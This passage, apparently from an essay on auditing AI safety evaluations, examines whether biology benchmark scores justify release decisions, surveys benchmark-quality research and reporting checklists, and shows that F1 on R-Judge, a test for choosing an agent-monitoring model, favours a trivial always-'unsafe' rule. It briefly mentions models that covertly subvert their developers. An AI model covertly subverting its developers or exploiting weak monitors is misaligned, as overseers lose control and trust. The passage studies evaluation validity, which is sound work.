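*Decision.* The claim covers novices, but trained biologists could also use the released model and may get more out of it. The developer would need a separate argument about them. It would also need to compare the cost of the safeguards with the harm they might prevent, because cheap safeguards could be worthwhile even if the model is probably harmless.

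Extrapolation is the weakest step because the others are easier to repair. The developer can improve the prompts and write more questions within weeks, but only a trial with people can show how scores relate to the help a model gives. If the task were as hard as Active Site's core workflow, about 6.6% of novices might complete it with or without the model. The trial would then need about 460 people in each group, six times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance that the 95% confidence interval excludes a doubling of the completion rate. If the task were easier and 30% completed it, again with or without the model, about 76 people in each group would be enough. The developer would learn less about the whole job from the easier task, so it might be sensible to test several of the job's harder stages separately.

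The developer should also have said in advance what would change its mind. It could have agreed to withdraw the claim if any version of the model, with any reasonable prompt, reached the experts' 79%, or if a trial found that the model had doubled novices' success at any important stage. The decision was already precarious under the first condition, because the model was four questions short on a test with a standard error of about four questions.

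Even an argument about an unchanged model needs an expiry date, because people find better ways to use old models, as Project Naptime did with GPT-4 Turbo, and users gain tools that did not exist when the developer ran the test. A reasonable expiry date would be six months after the test, or sooner if the developer changes the model, its tools or who can use it. For o1-preview, that would have been March 2025. By May, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had reached human level on the same questions, so the developer could not have reused the argument for a new model.

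The score supports only the claim that o1-preview, when given a list of possible answers, found planted errors in published protocols about as often as experts did. The audit does not establish that the model was dangerous.

### Tools for matching a claim to its evidence

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to decide what evidence a claim requires. Its first step is to ask whether the claim is about a criterion, which people can measure directly, or a construct. Accuracy on questions from a particular algebra textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. The next step is to ask whether the developer measured what the claim is about.

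If the developer measured the same thing it makes a claim about, the reviewer mainly has to check that the questions cover the subject (content validity) and that the result holds in other settings (external validity). If the developer measured one criterion and makes a claim about another, it also needs evidence that the first predicts the second (criterion validity). A claim about a construct requires the most evidence, including the correlations with related and unrelated tests that psychologists look for. Salaudeen and colleagues also include consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using the score.

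In the worked audit, help for novices is a criterion because a trial can measure it on a safe substitute task. The developer therefore needs evidence that protocol scores predict the results of such trials, which it can get without first settling what "biological weapons capability" is. A claim that the model lacks such a capability in general would be harder to defend, because the developer would also have to defend a theory of the capability.

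Salaudeen and colleagues use the framework to assess three increasingly broad claims based on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The narrowest is that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The broadest is that it has general reasoning abilities that go beyond human specialisms. They rate the evidence for each claim as reasonable, to be treated with caution, or insufficient, and acknowledge that these ratings are subjective. Two careful reviewers could therefore rate the same evidence differently, so reviewers should publish their reasons with their ratings.

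Four of the same researchers wrote a shorter version for policymakers, Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025). It reduces the framework to three questions: what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. A legislator could use these in a hearing. The third question is the hardest, though, and answering it for a claim about biology will usually require a biologist.

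A reviewer also needs to know how good the benchmark was to begin with. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences, with 29 experts reading the papers. These are some of their main counts:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
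| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were also contested. The percentages are approximate because a second expert, who read 46 of the papers, agreed only moderately with the first (average kappa of 0.52). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it may not describe private tests of dangerous capabilities. Still, if only about half of benchmark makers present evidence for the *intended* interpretation of their scores, a safety team that repurposes a benchmark will often have very little evidence for its own interpretation.

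Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define what they are measuring, try to measure nothing else, choose questions that represent the subject, and explain the limits of any material they reuse. They should also plan for leaked questions, use statistics to compare models, analyse the models' errors, and justify the claim that the test measures what they say it does. The advice on errors would be especially useful in the worked audit. If most of the 25 questions that o1-preview missed required facts found in any laboratory manual, those misses should do little to reassure the developer.

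Safety benchmarks have gaps too. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 34% list the risks they leave out, and 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. These rates don't measure how severe a failure would be or how often users would provoke one. Yu and colleagues calculate that two systems with similar failure rates can differ tenfold in risk when you account for how common harmful requests are in practice.

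### Tools for running and reporting the test

For the scoring link, a reviewer could compare the developer's procedure with the best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI evaluation bodies. The document covers automatically marked tests, from choosing one that suits the evaluator's objective to designing the protocol, experimenting with elicitation, writing the code, and running and debugging the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says one reason to update older procedures is that many treated the model as a chatbot answering a user. Models now often work as agents with tools, so such a test may understate what they can do.

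In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) provide a checklist of what developers should publish about chemical and biological benchmarks. They wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Its items closely match several steps of the audit. Under the checklist, a developer should say what results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, give an example question, and report which safeguards were on during the test. If it used a human baseline, it should describe how it recruited the participants and how their test differed from the model's. It should also state what would falsify its conclusions, whether it registered those conditions in advance, how long it allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, and whether anyone notably disagreed.

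The item on baselines matters for the protocol questions, which OpenAI made open-ended to make them harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test but warn that outsiders can't follow them without good documentation. A reader who compared a model's score on the open-ended version with the experts' 79% on the multiple-choice version would underestimate the model.

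Outsiders can apply the checklist without the developer's help. Reed and two co-authors (2025) used it to compare the published reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test. A company could complete every item for a test that has almost nothing to do with weapons, though readers could see this if the company answered honestly.

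These documents say little about what a test was made for, which matters when someone repurposes it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advice from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends first that evaluators state the intent of the evaluation and the uses it is meant to inform. If FutureHouse had listed the intended uses of LAB-Bench, a safety team would have known from the start whether its own use was among them.

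Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) gives advice on designing, running and reporting tests of a model's *propensity* to cause or contribute to harm, meaning what it does when a user makes a particular request. Anthropic explicitly distinguishes this from measuring specific capabilities. The advice would become relevant to the worked audit if the developer switched from arguing that its model couldn't help a novice to arguing that it would refuse to. That claim has its own links, and a score on protocol questions is no evidence for it.

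### A completed audit: R-Judge

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) audits four safety benchmarks for AI agents to determine whether a developer could use one of them to choose between models. Its clearest result concerns R-Judge, in which a model classifies records of an AI agent's actions as safe or unsafe. A developer might use the score to pick a model for monitoring other agents.

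R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines two measures. Precision, *P*, is the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Recall, *R*, is the share of the unsafe records that the model catches. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Now imagine a program that ignores the records and answers "unsafe" every time. It catches every unsafe record, so *R* = 1. Its verdicts are correct exactly as often as the records are unsafe, so *P* equals the share of unsafe records, π. Putting these into the formula gives

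F1 = 2π/(1 + π).

The people who built R-Judge labelled 52.7% of its 571 records unsafe. With π = 0.527, the program scores 1.054/1.527 ≈ 0.690.

Wang and colleagues had usable results from 21 real models. Five of them scored between 0.30 and 0.57, below the program, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. They could still score this low because F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record as harmless.

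Models that behave very differently can also have nearly the same F1. OpenAI's o3-mini cleared 97% of the harmless records but missed a little under half of the unsafe ones, and its F1 was 0.702. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B cleared only 4% of the harmless records, so it behaved much like the program, yet its published results imply an F1 of about 0.70. A developer choosing a monitor by F1 would see almost no difference between the two models. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of unsafe and harmless records that a model gets right, separates them clearly, at 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama, compared with 0.50 for the program.

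In terms of the six steps, the scoring link fails for this use, and changing the scoring rule would repair it. Statisticians already knew F1's weakness well, and a reviewer can calculate its effect on a particular test from the share of unsafe records alone. The program would score 0.89 if 80% of the records were unsafe and 0.18 if 10% were. A reviewer of any benchmark can start the same way, by calculating the score of a rule that ignores the content. For example, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions.

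Wang and colleagues also nearly generalised from too few models. Among their first seven, the models that were better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A safety team that has tested only a handful of models should be very cautious about any pattern between their scores. The study has a similar limitation, since the team ran each model only once on each benchmark.

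### Cost and the pace of releases

Companies release new models every few months, and few people are qualified to audit a biological risk assessment. McCaslin and colleagues note that evaluators already work under intense time pressure, which makes errors more likely. An audit could add to that pressure and still finish after the company has replaced the model.

Much of the argument from score to decision stays the same from one model to the next. The inference that a model would help novices because it can answer protocol questions is equally doubtful for every model, so a reviewer can examine it once, between releases. Only the scores, the elicitation and their margins of error need checking each time. These checks can be short, as with the R-Judge result, which required one formula and one percentage.

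Anthropic once proposed a similar division of labour for outside testing. A fast automated stage would cover a wide area and lean towards false alarms, and experts would run slower tests on any model it flagged. This saves time only if many models are not flagged. The older biology tests would now flag nearly every leading model, so nearly all of them would need the slower tests. A developer in that position could turn the safeguards on, run the audit after the release, and then relax the safeguards if the evidence allows.

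### Secrecy about hazardous questions

Reviewers need to see test questions to judge them, but developers have good reasons not to publish questions about weapons. Developers can instead disclose different details to different audiences. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) divides information about biological tests into three groups. Developers would publish information such as the main findings, example tasks and the study's limitations. They would share complete threat models and detailed methods within trusted networks, and keep specific weaknesses of the model private. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show an independent body any details they withhold from the public, and include that body's statement in their report.

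Vishwarupe and colleagues would also give a safety claim less weight when its evidence is secret. They want NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to require an inventory of safety claims with any paper that makes them. A claim would have full empirical standing if its authors can publish the material behind it, and strong but qualified standing if they can show that material only to confidential reviewers. If nobody outside can see the material, the authors could mention the claim as context but could not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release. This rule seems right to me for published research, because it lets authors protect dangerous material without gaining an advantage from doing so. But a conference has no power over a company's system card, so a regulator or the companies themselves would have to adopt the same rule for release decisions.

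Some outsiders now see much more than the public does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that in October the company began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk before their release, has published some of its reports independently of the developers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators inside a company try to verify or falsify its specific safety claims. This is close to the procedure here, although Apollo is concerned with models that covertly subvert their developers.

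The public still has to trust the people with access. For example, Vishwarupe and colleagues note that outsiders could not reproduce the important safety claims about Claude Mythos Preview, even though it came with a technical report, a risk assessment and evaluations by two outside groups.

### An outcome nobody can safely observe

The most serious objection is that the worked audit requires evidence that can't exist. The last step from any trial to a real weapon will always require judgement, so a critic could say that every argument, good or bad, will fail the audit.

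An audit can still distinguish stronger arguments from weaker ones, because most of the steps from score to decision are observable. Researchers can measure whether a model's answers are correct, whether novices understand them, and whether the novices can then do comparable work with a harmless virus. An argument is much stronger if it relies on judgement only for the step from a harmless virus to a dangerous one than if it relies on judgement for everything after a multiple-choice quiz. Developers can also test the predictions an argument makes. If higher scores indicate more help, novices using a higher-scoring model should do better with the harmless virus, and an experiment could show that they don't.

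Engineers reason in a similar way about rare disasters, including ones they have never seen happen. Yu and colleagues describe how safety engineers estimate the probability of a dangerous failure while explicitly allowing for uncertainty, changes in the environment and failures that depend on one another. Their estimates benefit from long records of how components fail, and AI developers have no comparable records yet. The reviewer should note this gap in the verdict, and a developer that can't fill it should make a narrower claim.

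### Who has to prove what

The testing Standards require the user of a score to justify any new interpretation of it, and here the user is the developer. Developers can object that no company can prove its model would never help anyone cause harm, so a strict reviewer could block every release, including models that would help doctors and vaccine researchers.

The procedure avoids this problem by requiring whoever makes a claim to support it. A developer that says its model would not double novices' success has to support that claim, which is narrow enough to test, and so does a critic who says the model would double it. If neither can, the tests have not settled the matter, and the company has to decide based on its prior estimate of the danger and how bad each kind of mistake would be, as in the probability example. It should publish both judgments, since the decision then depends mostly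 on them.

The amount of evidence required should also depend on whether the company can reverse its decision. McCaslin and colleagues point out that releasing a model's weights is often irreversible. A company that keeps the weights can add a filter the day after a bad result, so it can reasonably release the model on weaker evidence, provided someone keeps looking for bad results. A company that publishes the weights has to get the argument right beforehand, and an expiry date is of little use because the company can't recall the copies.
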